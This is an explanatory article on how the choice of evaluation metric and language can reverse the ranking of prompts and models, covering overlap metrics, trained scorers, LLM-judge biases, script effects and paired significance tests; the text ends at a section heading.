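# Does the choice of metric change which prompt or model looks best? Ranking reversals across metrics and languages

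## Metrics, rankings and what counts as a reversal

Anyone who builds something on a large language model has to choose a model and a prompt, the instructions that the model responds to. The usual procedure is to run each candidate on the same test questions or documents, score the outputs and keep the candidate with the highest average score. However, almost every task has several possible scoring rules, and they do not always rank the candidates in the same order. A team that uses one rule may adopt a prompt that another rule would rank last.

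Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, found a case of this in translation. They had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese under four prompts: a bare instruction to translate, an expert translator role, a description of where the text had appeared, and a brief that combined role and context. Two automatic scores, BLEU and BERTScore (both explained below), measured how closely each output resembled a professional's translation. Two experienced translators also marked the errors in each output and agreed on a score out of 10 for it.

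| Prompt | BLEU | BERTScore | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 48.80 | 0.7241 | 7.84 |
| Publication context | 48.37 | 0.7201 | 8.30 |
| Expert role | 48.28 | 0.7142 | 8.35 |
| Brief | 46.59 | 0.7052 | 8.66 |

The bare instruction scores highest on BLEU and BERTScore, but the brief gets the highest marks from the translators, and the rest of the ranking changes too. The study is small, with 12 translations per prompt (four editorials, with each prompt written in three languages). Even so, the brief's lead in human score over each of the other prompts was statistically significant. The role and context prompts were too close to separate.

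From here on, a system is whatever a study ranks, either a model or a model under one prompting strategy (a way of instructing it). A metric is any rule that turns an output into a score, including grading by people. A reference is the human-written answer, summary or translation that a metric compares an output with.

### Families of metric

The simplest metrics suit questions with short answers. *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, used two of them. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference, ignoring punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats answer and reference as unordered bags of words and counts the words they share:

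- precision P = shared words / words in the answer
- recall R = shared words / words in the reference
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has several references, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over questions. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference is "Sweden" and the model answers "The country is Sweden". The answer is correct, but precision is 1/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is only 0.40. SQuAD's rule about articles drops "the", which raises F1 to 0.50. Exact match is zero either way. *SQuAD* also scored one person's answers against other people's, and even these reached only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1.

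BLEU, for many years the standard metric in machine translation, measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a correct word doesn't raise the score. BLEU pools the counts over the whole test set, usually takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n from 1 to 4, and penalizes very short outputs. ROUGE, common in summarization, mainly measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the summary. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

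None of these metrics gives full credit for a paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, point out that for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Their metric uses a pretrained language model to turn each word, in its context, into a vector (a list of numbers), then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text. Recall is the average of these best similarities over the reference's words, precision is the average over the output's words, and F1 combines the two by the formula above.

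Trained scorers learn directly from human grades. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained models that use the source sentence, the output and the reference to predict human judgments of translations. They trained separate versions on different kinds of judgment. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes another version that works without a reference. Two scores labeled COMET may therefore come from different scorers.

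A judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs, following instructions called the judge prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the judge prompt. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, also covers judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict and judges that rate several qualities separately.

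Human grading also takes several forms. In direct assessment, a grader gives each translation a number from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the grader marks every error and its severity, and a formula converts the marks into a score. The annotator instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describe a minor error as wording that could be better or more natural, and give a seriously changed meaning as an example of a major one. Studies that report MQM scores can use different formulas. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, assign 5 points for most major errors, 1 for most minor ones, 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 25 for a passage too garbled to count as a translation, so a lower total is better. Lai and Li start from 10 and subtract 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 per error.

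The choice between human rating methods can matter as much as the choice between human ratings and an automatic metric. Freitag and colleagues compared ten sets of English-to-German translations, three of them by people. One of the human translations came last in the official human ratings from the 2020 WMT competition, an annual contest for translation systems. Professional translators using MQM ranked it third, behind the other two human translations.

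### Prompting strategies

A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the task. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of worked examples. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model for intermediate reasoning steps before the answer. Other strategies assign a role, describe the audience, or prescribe the form of the answer, which can change some metrics a great deal. Chen and colleagues tested three answering prompts with the same model, GPT-4o-mini, on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long personal conversations. Average token F1 was 18.7, 36.1 and 52.9, with the highest score for the prompt that asked for terse answers. They attribute the whole difference to answer length and use a judge instead of F1.

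Work in languages other than English adds the choice of which parts of the prompt to put into English. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) divides the prompt into the instruction, the context (the text the model has to work on), the examples and the requested output. Direct inference keeps everything in the user's language, pre-translation puts everything into English, and selective pre-translation puts only some parts into English. Since each part can be in either language, most tasks have 8 zero-shot and 16 few-shot configurations.

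*MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) compares models across 70 languages using three kinds of prompting, all with the instruction in English. Monolingual prompting uses examples in the language of the test question, while zero-shot cross-lingual prompting uses English examples. Translate-test prompting also uses English examples, but machine-translates the question into English. Monolingual prompting in *MEGA* therefore differs from direct inference in *Beyond English*, where the instruction is also in the user's language, so results about one may not apply to the other.

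### Gaps and reversals

The gap between two systems is the difference between their mean scores under one metric in one language. A reversal is a pair of systems whose gap has opposite signs under two metrics or in two languages.

Ahuja and colleagues report both F1 and exact match for question answering, averaged over languages. They compare GPT-4 with mBERT, an older and much smaller model trained specifically for the task. On the question set XQuAD, GPT-4 led by 3.8 points on F1 (68.3 to 64.5) but trailed by 2.8 points on exact match (46.6 to 49.4), so the ranking reversed. On another set, TyDiQA-GoldP, the ranking did not reverse, because GPT-4 led by 11.8 points on F1 and by 7.0 on exact match.

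When a lower score is better, as with the MQM totals of Freitag and colleagues, the sign of the gap must be flipped first. Ties do not count as reversals. For example, Lai and Li's bare and context prompts both score 48.02 when BLEU is averaged over sentences. A reversal is established if both of the opposite gaps pass a significance test. Significance matters because *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that changing only the random seed or the size of the test sample can change the order of prompts.

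An interaction is weaker than a reversal. It means that the gap between two prompts or models changes size with the metric or the language, whether or not it changes sign. Ahuja and colleagues found that translating the question into English first raised GPT-4's accuracy on Burmese story completion from 77.6% to 93.2%. In languages with plenty of training data, they generally found that translating first and using the original language worked about equally well. Translating first clearly helps more in Burmese, but this alone does not show that it is the worse choice in any other language.

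### Three ways to count reversals

How often rankings flip depends heavily on what counts as a flip. Suppose metric 1 ranks four systems in the order A, B, C, D. Metric 2 ranks them B, A, C, D, and metric 3 ranks them A, D, C, B.

Kendall's tau is a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, and it runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for exactly the opposite order. Four systems make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Only AB changes order between metrics 1 and 2, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. BC, BD and CD change order between metrics 1 and 3, so tau is (3 − 3) / 6 = 0. In the table of Chinese translations, tau between BLEU and the human scores is −1.

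| Compared with metric 1 | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 2 (B, A, C, D) | 1 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | changes to B |
| Metric 3 (A, D, C, B) | 3 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.20 | still A |

Spearman's rho, the other common rank correlation, is calculated from the number of places d that each system moves. With n systems and no ties, rho is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). For metric 2, A and B each move one place, so the squared distances add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Rho is often higher than tau on the same data, so a rho from one study and a tau from another are not comparable.

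Without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs, so a published tau can be converted into that share. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models under three wordings of the task prompt and found a mean tau of 0.615 between the rankings. This corresponds to roughly 19% of pairs changing order, or about 20 of the 105. Individual models moved by up to 10 places, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed separate.

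For someone who will use only one system, the share of cases with a new winner usually matters more than tau, and the two can differ widely. In the invented rankings, metric 2 agrees fairly well with metric 1 but ranks a different system first, while metric 3 ranks the same system first despite showing no overall agreement with metric 1. The more systems there are, the less a change at the top affects the correlation. If two metrics rank ten systems identically except that the first two swap places, the winner changes, but only 1 pair in 45 is reversed, tau is 0.96 and rho is 0.99.

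Zhang and colleagues measured the same effect on translations from English into Czech. They built 10,000 artificial systems by picking, for each sentence, the output of one real system at random. BLEU's scores for these systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.993 with human scores. (Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores lie to a straight line, not whether the order agrees.) They then repeatedly drew 100 of the artificial systems and found that BLEU's top choice was also the human top choice in 15% of draws. A correlation of 0.99 therefore doesn't guarantee that a metric will pick the best system. Mixing outputs this way produces systems of very similar quality, though, so the best of a group of real systems will often be easier to identify.

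### What a study ranks and what it holds fixed

Studies of metrics may rank systems, judges or judge prompts, and their results are easy to mix up. *VākQA* (2026), a study of spoken question answering in Telugu, ranks judges by how well their scores agree with human scores. Google's Gemini as judge reached a tau of 0.77 and a rho of 0.86, while token F1 reached a tau of 0.43. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) ranks judge prompts, varying both the judge model and its instructions across several languages. The "prompting strategy" in its title is the judge's, not the task model's.

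Which judge agrees best with people can change while the top-ranked system stays the same, because a judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still get the averages in the right order. On the text questions in *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of open-ended questions about local knowledge, the best judge's scores correlated with human scores above 0.95 in most conditions when the comparison was between systems. For single answers, judge models reached only about 0.6 to 0.8. The tau in Rei and colleagues also measures agreement on single sentences. It counts how often a metric gives the better of two translations the higher score, and ties count against the metric.

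A study can also vary one object and rank another. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge prompt and measured how the ranking of the evaluated models changed. For correctness of answers to SQuAD questions, tau between the resulting rankings averaged 0.18. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, the ranking never changed.

One common comparison of system rankings keeps the outputs the same and changes only the metric, so any reversal must come from the scoring. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) used this comparison to check its own results. It scored translations by the share that reached 80 points on an MQM scale, by their average MQM score, and by a single overall grade from a judge, and reported that the ranking of models remained stable.

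The other comparison keeps the metric the same and changes the language. Mondshine and colleagues report F1 scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo answering questions from XQuAD, and from these we can work out the scores for both pure strategies. In German, putting the whole prompt into English scored about 0.78 and leaving it all in German scored about 0.72. In Arabic, the English prompt scored about 0.31 and the Arabic one about 0.40. The better strategy changes with the language, but here much more than the scoring has changed. The model wrote different answers, the translation software handled a different language, and word overlap may behave differently in Arabic. A reversal between languages can therefore be a real difference in what works for German and Arabic speakers, which a better metric would not remove.

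## Why two metrics can order the same outputs differently

Every metric makes mistakes, but many of them leave the ranking alone. If a metric takes 10 points off every system, all the gaps stay the same size. The order changes only when the mistakes favor one system over another. Write b for the number of points by which a metric overrates a system, with a negative b if it underrates it. Then for systems 1 and 2:

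gap under the metric = true gap + (b₁ − b₂)

A reversal happens when b₁ − b₂ has the opposite sign from the true gap and is larger in magnitude. The true gap is the difference on the standard that the metric stands in for, usually human scores.

*SciTrek* (2025) tests models with questions about long collections of scientific articles. Exact match gives no credit for a list with one wrong item, and this penalized all the models heavily. Scores generally rose substantially under F1, with OpenAI's o4-mini going from 46.5 to 63.8 on one set of long inputs, but the ranking of the models didn't change.

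A metric can change the order of systems by underrating some more than others. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) estimated how far XCOMET, a trained metric, overrated or underrated each of 15 Chinese-to-English translation systems. The paper calculated the average human score for each XCOMET score across all systems, used these averages to predict each system's human score, and compared the prediction with the actual score. Human graders ranked Lan-BridgeMT first, at −2.10 (zero means no errors), and GPT-4 second, at −2.31. XCOMET underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.82 points and GPT-4 by 0.49. The difference between these errors, 0.33, is larger than the 0.21 gap between the two systems' human scores, so GPT-4 moved into first place.

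A system can also drop in the ranking when the metric has almost no bias for or against it. The prediction for ONLINE-A was off by only 0.03, but the system fell from sixth to eighth because XCOMET overrated the two systems just below it. XCOMET agreed with human scores better than any other metric in the 2023 WMT contest, so a high correlation doesn't rule out this problem. *Favi-Score* (2024) reports that metrics that pick the better of two outputs are also more biased on some systems than on others, and that this affects the ranking.

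### Length

Token F1 falls with every extra word, even in a correct answer. Suppose that the reference is "Marie Curie" and a model answers "It was Marie Curie who discovered it". Two of the seven words match, so precision is 2/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.44. Now compare a terse prompt that produces bare names with a wordy one that produces sentences like this. If wrong answers share no words with the reference and the judge makes no mistakes, the scores are:

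| Prompt | Correct answers | Token F1 | Correctness judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wordy | 70% | 0.70 × 0.44 = 0.31 | 0.70 |

A correct answer that contains all r words of the reference plus e others has an F1 of 2r / (2r + e). The wordy prompt wins only if its correct answers average more than about 0.86 (0.60 / 0.70). With a two-word reference, one extra word lowers F1 to 0.80, which is below that threshold. With a 15-word reference, the wordy prompt still wins with four extra words and ties with five.

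The number of extra words in a model's answer depends on the task. Chen and colleagues point out that models answer LoCoMo's questions about personal conversations in full sentences. They found a smaller effect on HotpotQA, where the reference answers are names and dates.

A long correct answer can get a lower F1 than a short wrong one. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), a comparison of programs that store past conversations for a model to consult, gives an example where the reference answer is "7 May 2023". The answer "Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023" gets an F1 of 0.375, while the wrong date "8 May 2023" gets 0.667. The programs come with different answering prompts, so some produce longer answers than others. To remove this difference, the researchers shortened all the answers and rescored them. MemTree overtook MemoryOS and LightMem overtook Mem0, so 2 of the 15 pairs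 changed order. Zep stayed first, and its lead over the runner-up grew from 0.2 to 4.4 points. The gaps in both reversed pairs were below two points, and without a significance test they may be noise.

Length matters less when both sides of a comparison are about equally wordy. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured how much worse models answer when a question arrives in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. The average loss was 4.1 points under token F1 and 3.8 under a judge, and no significant loss under one metric became a significant gain under the other. The metrics probably agree because the same model answers in both conditions, so its wordiness lowers its scores by about the same amount in each.

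### Wording that differs from the reference

Overlap metrics treat a synonym and a factual error alike. Without its articles, the reference "The team lost the championship game" has four words. "The team lost the title game" and "The team won the championship game" each match three of them, so both score 0.75. A system that always finds the right fact but always uses one synonym therefore averages 0.75, while a system that copies the reference's wording but gets the key word wrong in 20% of answers averages 0.95. A judge that checks the facts would reverse the order, giving the first system 1.00 and the second 0.80.

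The "title game" example comes from *ListQA* (2026), which scores lists of facts both by overlap and with a judge. The judge accepted paraphrases that the overlap metric missed, while the overlap metric gave credit for wrong years in otherwise matching text. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found worse cases among 1,176 answers, including one that got a perfect F1 for naming the group ℤ₂ where the reference was 2ℤ, a different mathematical object.

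Rewording a correct answer can greatly lower its F1 score. *HIVMedQA* (2025), a paper on a set of questions about HIV care, scored reworded versions of its reference answers against the originals. The reworded answers were correct by construction, but their F1 was only 0.53. A system that leads another by a few points of F1 may therefore have wording closer to the references rather than more accurate answers.

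Extra references help because token F1 takes the best match among them, as *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) sets out formally. But no list of references covers every acceptable answer. In an error analysis in *PEDANTS* (2024), exact match rejected about 90% of the answers that people accepted, often because the model gave more detail than the reference. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that see only the references also give low scores to correct answers that the references omit, and averaging several such judges doesn't help because they share the error.

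Wording matters more when answers can be phrased more freely. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) presents a method for training models to have appropriate confidence, in which a judge decides whether two answers mean the same thing. The paper also tested token F1 in place of the judge and measured the effect on AUROC, which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, where answers are short, the replacement lowered AUROC by at most 0.019. On MSMARCO, where answers are free-form sentences, AUROC fell by 0.149 for one model and 0.131 for another.

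A reversal requires one system to depart from the reference more than the other. A prompt that asks for natural, idiomatic writing might well cause this, which could partly explain why the translation brief in Lai and Li's study came last on BLEU and first with the translators.

### Different qualities

Sometimes neither metric is wrong. Suppose a reference lists four side effects of a drug. System A names two of them and nothing else. System B names all four, plus four that the drug doesn't have.

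| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A doctor who wants to overlook nothing would choose B, while someone who will print the list without checking it would choose A. Their F1 scores are equal, which is right only for a user who cares equally about both kinds of mistake.

The length penalty can be deliberate. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses token F1 to test whether models that read images and text follow instructions. When the expected answer is the single word "positive", extra words lower the score, which the researchers treat as weaker instruction-following. If the users in the Marie Curie example asked for a name only, the terse prompt is better at following instructions, although the wordy one is better at finding the answer.

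Rankings can still differ when a person or a judge gives one overall grade, because the grade contains a hidden weighting of separate qualities. Suppose system A averages 3.6 out of 4 for coherence and 2.8 for completeness, and system B averages 3.0 and 3.3. With equal weights, A leads by 3.20 to 3.15. If completeness counts double, B leads by 3.20 to 3.07. Two graders could therefore agree on every coherence and completeness score but choose different winners because they weight the two qualities differently.

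### Biases of judges

An LLM judge can recognize a paraphrase, but judges commonly err by being too lenient. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten elements that a full answer should contain. It accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

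This kind of leniency doesn't change the order if it applies equally to both systems. If two systems are right 60% and 70% of the time, and the same error rates apply to whole answers, the judge gives them 0.64 and 0.73. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the order stays the same. The weaker system overtakes the stronger one only if its wrong answers are so much more persuasive that the judge accepts about a third of them, compared with 10.4% of the stronger system's.

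Two metrics could order the same outputs differently when the systems that produced them fail in different ways. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task. An agent that tends to stop early would therefore gain more from these errors than one that finishes but makes visible mistakes.

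A judge can also be stricter than human graders. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions about statutes, human graders accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but short on detail. The check covered only one model's answers, so it can't show whether this strictness would change a ranking. A judge may also reject an answer that matches the reference. *Memory in the LLM Era* describes a conversation in which a teacher says that their astronomy course treats Pluto as a planet. The judge marked a correct report of this as wrong because Pluto is officially a dwarf planet.

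Judges also differ in how answer length affects their verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 judge pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was a padded version of the other, so a fair verdict would be a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
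|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The last column comes from pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A prompt that produces bulleted answers could therefore beat an equally good one that produces paragraphs, and the size of its advantage would depend on the judge. Stronger judges seem less susceptible to this kind of bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the effect of adding meaningless padding was 0.547 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the much stronger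 MiniMax models.

A judge's preference for its own answers is the bias that most directly threatens a comparison of models. It is hard to measure, because a model may rank its own answers highly simply because they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had every model rank all the answers with the names removed. They compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven, which cancels out the answer's quality. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average, including models whose answers the others ranked among the weakest. The preference remained when the judges had no grading criteria, and it weakened slightly when they were told which model had written each answer.

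If all eight models judge, each gets one favorable vote in eight, so part of the bias is shared, whereas a single judge's bias benefits only its own model. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that Qwen tied for first place on MT-Bench when it was the judge, but the five-judge panel as a whole ranked it last. A panel with several models from one company may still favor that company's models, since research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has found that judges also favor models from their own family.

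Collecting more verdicts reduces noise but not bias. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) ranked models twice from the same MT-Bench comparisons, with and without a correction for judge effects. Even with all the data, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.80, so about one pair of models in ten changed order.

### Word boundaries, inflection and names

Overlap metrics depend on how text is split into words. The usual method, splitting at spaces, works poorly in many languages. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a whole phrase counts as one word. If the reference is 北京 (Beijing) and the answer is 在北京 (in Beijing), token F1 is zero, while the English equivalent scores 0.67.

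Splitting Chinese into characters fixes this but can give wrong answers partial credit. The correct answer now scores 0.80, but the wrong answer 南京 (Nanjing) scores 0.50 because it shares a character with 北京 (Beijing). *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses this kind of splitting for Chinese and Japanese in the multilingual question set MKQA, and warns that F1 in these languages is not comparable with F1 in the others. Exact match and F1 can still agree on comparisons within a language. For answers of at least two tokens, giving the models the first token as a hint raised both metrics in all 112 combinations of model and language.

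Inflection causes mismatches even in languages that put spaces between words. "In Helsinki" is "Helsingissä" in Finnish, and "in Ankara" is "Ankara'da" in Turkish, and neither form matches the bare name. If one prompt produces bare names and is right 50% of the time, and another produces "in Helsinki" or "Helsingissä" and is right 80% of the time, the second prompt scores higher in English (0.53 to 0.50) but lower in Finnish (0 to 0.50). Each prompt is equally accurate in both languages, so the reversal comes entirely from the metric.

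Evidence from summaries suggests that a metric's agreement with human ratings depends partly on how a language inflects its words. For *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) collected about 20,000 human ratings of summaries in eight languages. In agglutinative languages such as Turkish, words consist of clearly separable parts. In fusional languages such as Arabic, Hebrew and Spanish, the parts are harder to separate, and one ending can carry several meanings. Metrics like ROUGE agreed less with people in the fusional languages than in the agglutinative ones or in Chinese and Yoruba, where words change little. Better word splitting improved agreement considerably in fusional languages with rich inflection, and in some cases turned a negative correlation into a positive one. The summaries came from only two models, and the researchers had deliberately damaged a third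 of them, so the results rank metrics but provide little evidence of how often systems would change places.

Mondshine and colleagues also mention that some ROUGE programs delete characters outside the Latin alphabet. In an Arabic summary, this could leave little more than numbers and foreign names written in Latin letters, so the score would rank systems by how well they reproduce those.

Names transliterated between scripts have several accepted spellings. Against the reference "Muammar Gaddafi", the answer "Muammar Qaddafi" gets an F1 of 0.50. A strategy that translates the question into English and the answer back probably produces such mismatches more often than one that stays in the original language, so F1 can penalize the two strategies unequally.

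### Trained scorers and scripts

Metrics such as COMET don't count matching words, but they handle some scripts better than others. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, tested this on English sentences translated into Gujarati, Tamil, Malayalam, Marathi and Hindi, with 1,400 for each language. They converted the translations and references into Latin letters and scored them again. The content and the human ratings stayed the same, so any change in the COMET score must come from the script. The score of one error-free Malayalam translation dropped from 94.4 to 56.2.

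The average score fell by 15.1 points in Gujarati, 14.0 in Malayalam, 7.2 in Tamil and 3.4 in Hindi, and rose by 1.0 in Marathi. Agreement with human ratings fell in all five languages. In Tamil, Spearman's rho for individual translations fell from 0.63 to 0.24. Salvin and Hingmire trace this to the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces before a model processes it. Tamil text converted to Latin letters needs 78% more pieces, and each carries 68% less information. As evidence, they note that COMET lost far more agreement than BLEU, which has no such component. But no one rated the converted text, and the model's lack of training on Indian languages in Latin letters might have a similar effect.

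They also report that script accounts for 22.9% of the variation in COMET scores when all five languages keep their own scripts. This figure may be too high, because the translations also differ in quality. Errors of the highest severity occur in 661 Marathi and 535 Hindi translations, but in only 35 Gujarati ones. But Tamil has 429, and its average COMET score is almost as high as Gujarati's.

Salvin and Hingmire distinguish two problems with COMET. Scores in different scripts occupy different ranges, so 75 in Hindi and 75 in Gujarati don't indicate the same quality. COMET also becomes worse at telling good translations from bad ones within one script. Their correction, COMET-QN, addresses the first problem. It sorts the n scores for one language and script, converts each rank into a position, rank / (n + 1), and replaces the score with the value at that position in a common reference distribution.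 Agreement with human ratings rose from 0.300 to 0.399 across all languages and both scripts together, but it stayed the same within each language because the correction doesn't change the order of that language's translations. The correction also assumes that translations into all the languages are about equally good, so it would erase a real difference in quality between them.

Keeping the order of individual translations does not guarantee the order of systems, which depends on averages. The paper works through five Gujarati scores, and we can assign four of them to two imaginary systems:

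| System | Original scores | Average | Corrected scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.41, 80.33 | 78.37 | 77.27, 91.48 | 84.38 |
| B | 78.14, 78.24 | 78.19 | 83.14, 87.58 | 85.36 |

The correction moves system B ahead of system A because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Adding the same number of points to every Gujarati score would have kept A ahead.

Different score ranges do not harm the choice of a system within one language as long as all the systems write in the same script. If one model answers in Malayalam script and another in Latin letters, the bias is unequal and could easily decide the ranking. The loss of sensitivity is a problem in either case. A second correction, which uses information about the tokenizer, recovered an average of 17.1% of the lost sensitivity in languages it had not been trained on, but made results for Marathi worse.

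The way text is divided also affects measures of how well a model predicts it. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares ten languages using 50 small models, each trained on a single language. The measures are based on surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. Chinese ranked last on surprisal per byte and per character because it needs fewer bytes and characters to express the same content. Surprisal per token gave a conflicting order because it mostly favored models with small vocabularies, which split text into more tokens. The researchers recommend comparing total surprisal for sentences with the same meaning.

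These rankings are of languages, not systems. Within one language, a given text has the same number of bytes for every model, so dividing by bytes can't change which model is ahead. Dividing by tokens can change it, because models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If one model has a total surprisal of 100 over 20 tokens and another has 110 over 25, the first predicts the text better, but the second has the better score per token, 4.4 against 5.0.

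## Testing whether one reversal is more than noise

Two metrics can also disagree by chance. Suppose we test a terse prompt and a wordy prompt on the same 300 questions and score the answers with token F1 and with a judge that gives 0 to 100 points. The gap, wordy minus terse, is −3.0 points under F1 and +2.0 under the judge. That is a reversal, but another 300 questions of the same kind would give different gaps, and one of them might change sign. Assume the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is 1.2 points for the F1 gap and 1.5 for the judge gap.

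### Pairing the questions

Because both prompts answered the same questions, the calculation should start from the difference between their scores on each question. The gap is the average of these 300 differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √300. Working with differences removes much of the effect of difficulty. A question that is hard for both prompts lowers both scores but barely changes the difference. For systems A and B,

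Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is large when both do well and badly on the same questions.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates how large the gap between two models must be to be significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model solves about half of them, the gap must be about 11 percentage points in an unpaired analysis, but typically only 8 in a paired analysis, which compares the models problem by problem.

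This formula works for metrics that are averages over questions, such as token F1, but not for BLEU, which pools its counts over the whole test set. *Appendix - Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks* (2018) recommends the bootstrap or a permutation test for BLEU and ROUGE, in the paired version when both systems ran on the same data.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates the drawing of new test sets by resampling the existing one. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) describes the procedure for two systems and one metric, and it extends easily to two metrics:

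1. Draw 300 questions at random from the 300, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both prompts' scores on the drawn questions under both metrics, and record the F1 gap and the judge gap.
3. Repeat the first two steps several thousand times.
4. For each metric, take the middle 95% of the recorded gaps as the confidence interval.

Both prompts need the same draw, or the benefit of pairing is lost. Using that draw for both metrics also shows how strongly the two gaps are correlated, which affects the chance rate of reversals discussed below.

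In the example, the 95% interval would run from about −5.4 to −0.6 for the F1 gap and from −0.9 to 4.9 for the judge gap. The share of draws on the other side of zero, a rough one-sided p-value, would be about 0.6% for F1 and 9% for the judge.

### The paired permutation test

A permutation test starts from the assumption that the two systems are equally good. If so, the labels on the scores carry no information, and swapping them should make no difference. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, use this test to compare translation systems. For the two prompts, it works as follows:

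1. Toss a coin for each question, and swap the two prompts' scores if it lands heads.
2. Calculate the gap again.
3. Repeat many times. Thompson and colleagues use 1,000 repetitions.
4. Take the share of repetitions with a gap at least as large as the real one as the one-sided p-value.

For example, if the differences on three questions are +20, +10 and −5, their sum is 25. Choosing the sign of each difference by coin toss gives eight equally likely sums, which are 35, 25, 15, 5, −5, −15, −25 and −35. Two of the eight are at least 25, so p is 0.25. With only three questions, p can't fall below 1/8, even if every difference favors the same prompt.

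The test assumes more than equal averages. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) states the assumption as independence between the scores and the system labels. A prompt that alternates between excellent and terrible answers violates that assumption even if its average matches that of a steadier prompt. With several hundred questions, the two methods usually give similar p-values for an average score.

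### Both gaps must pass

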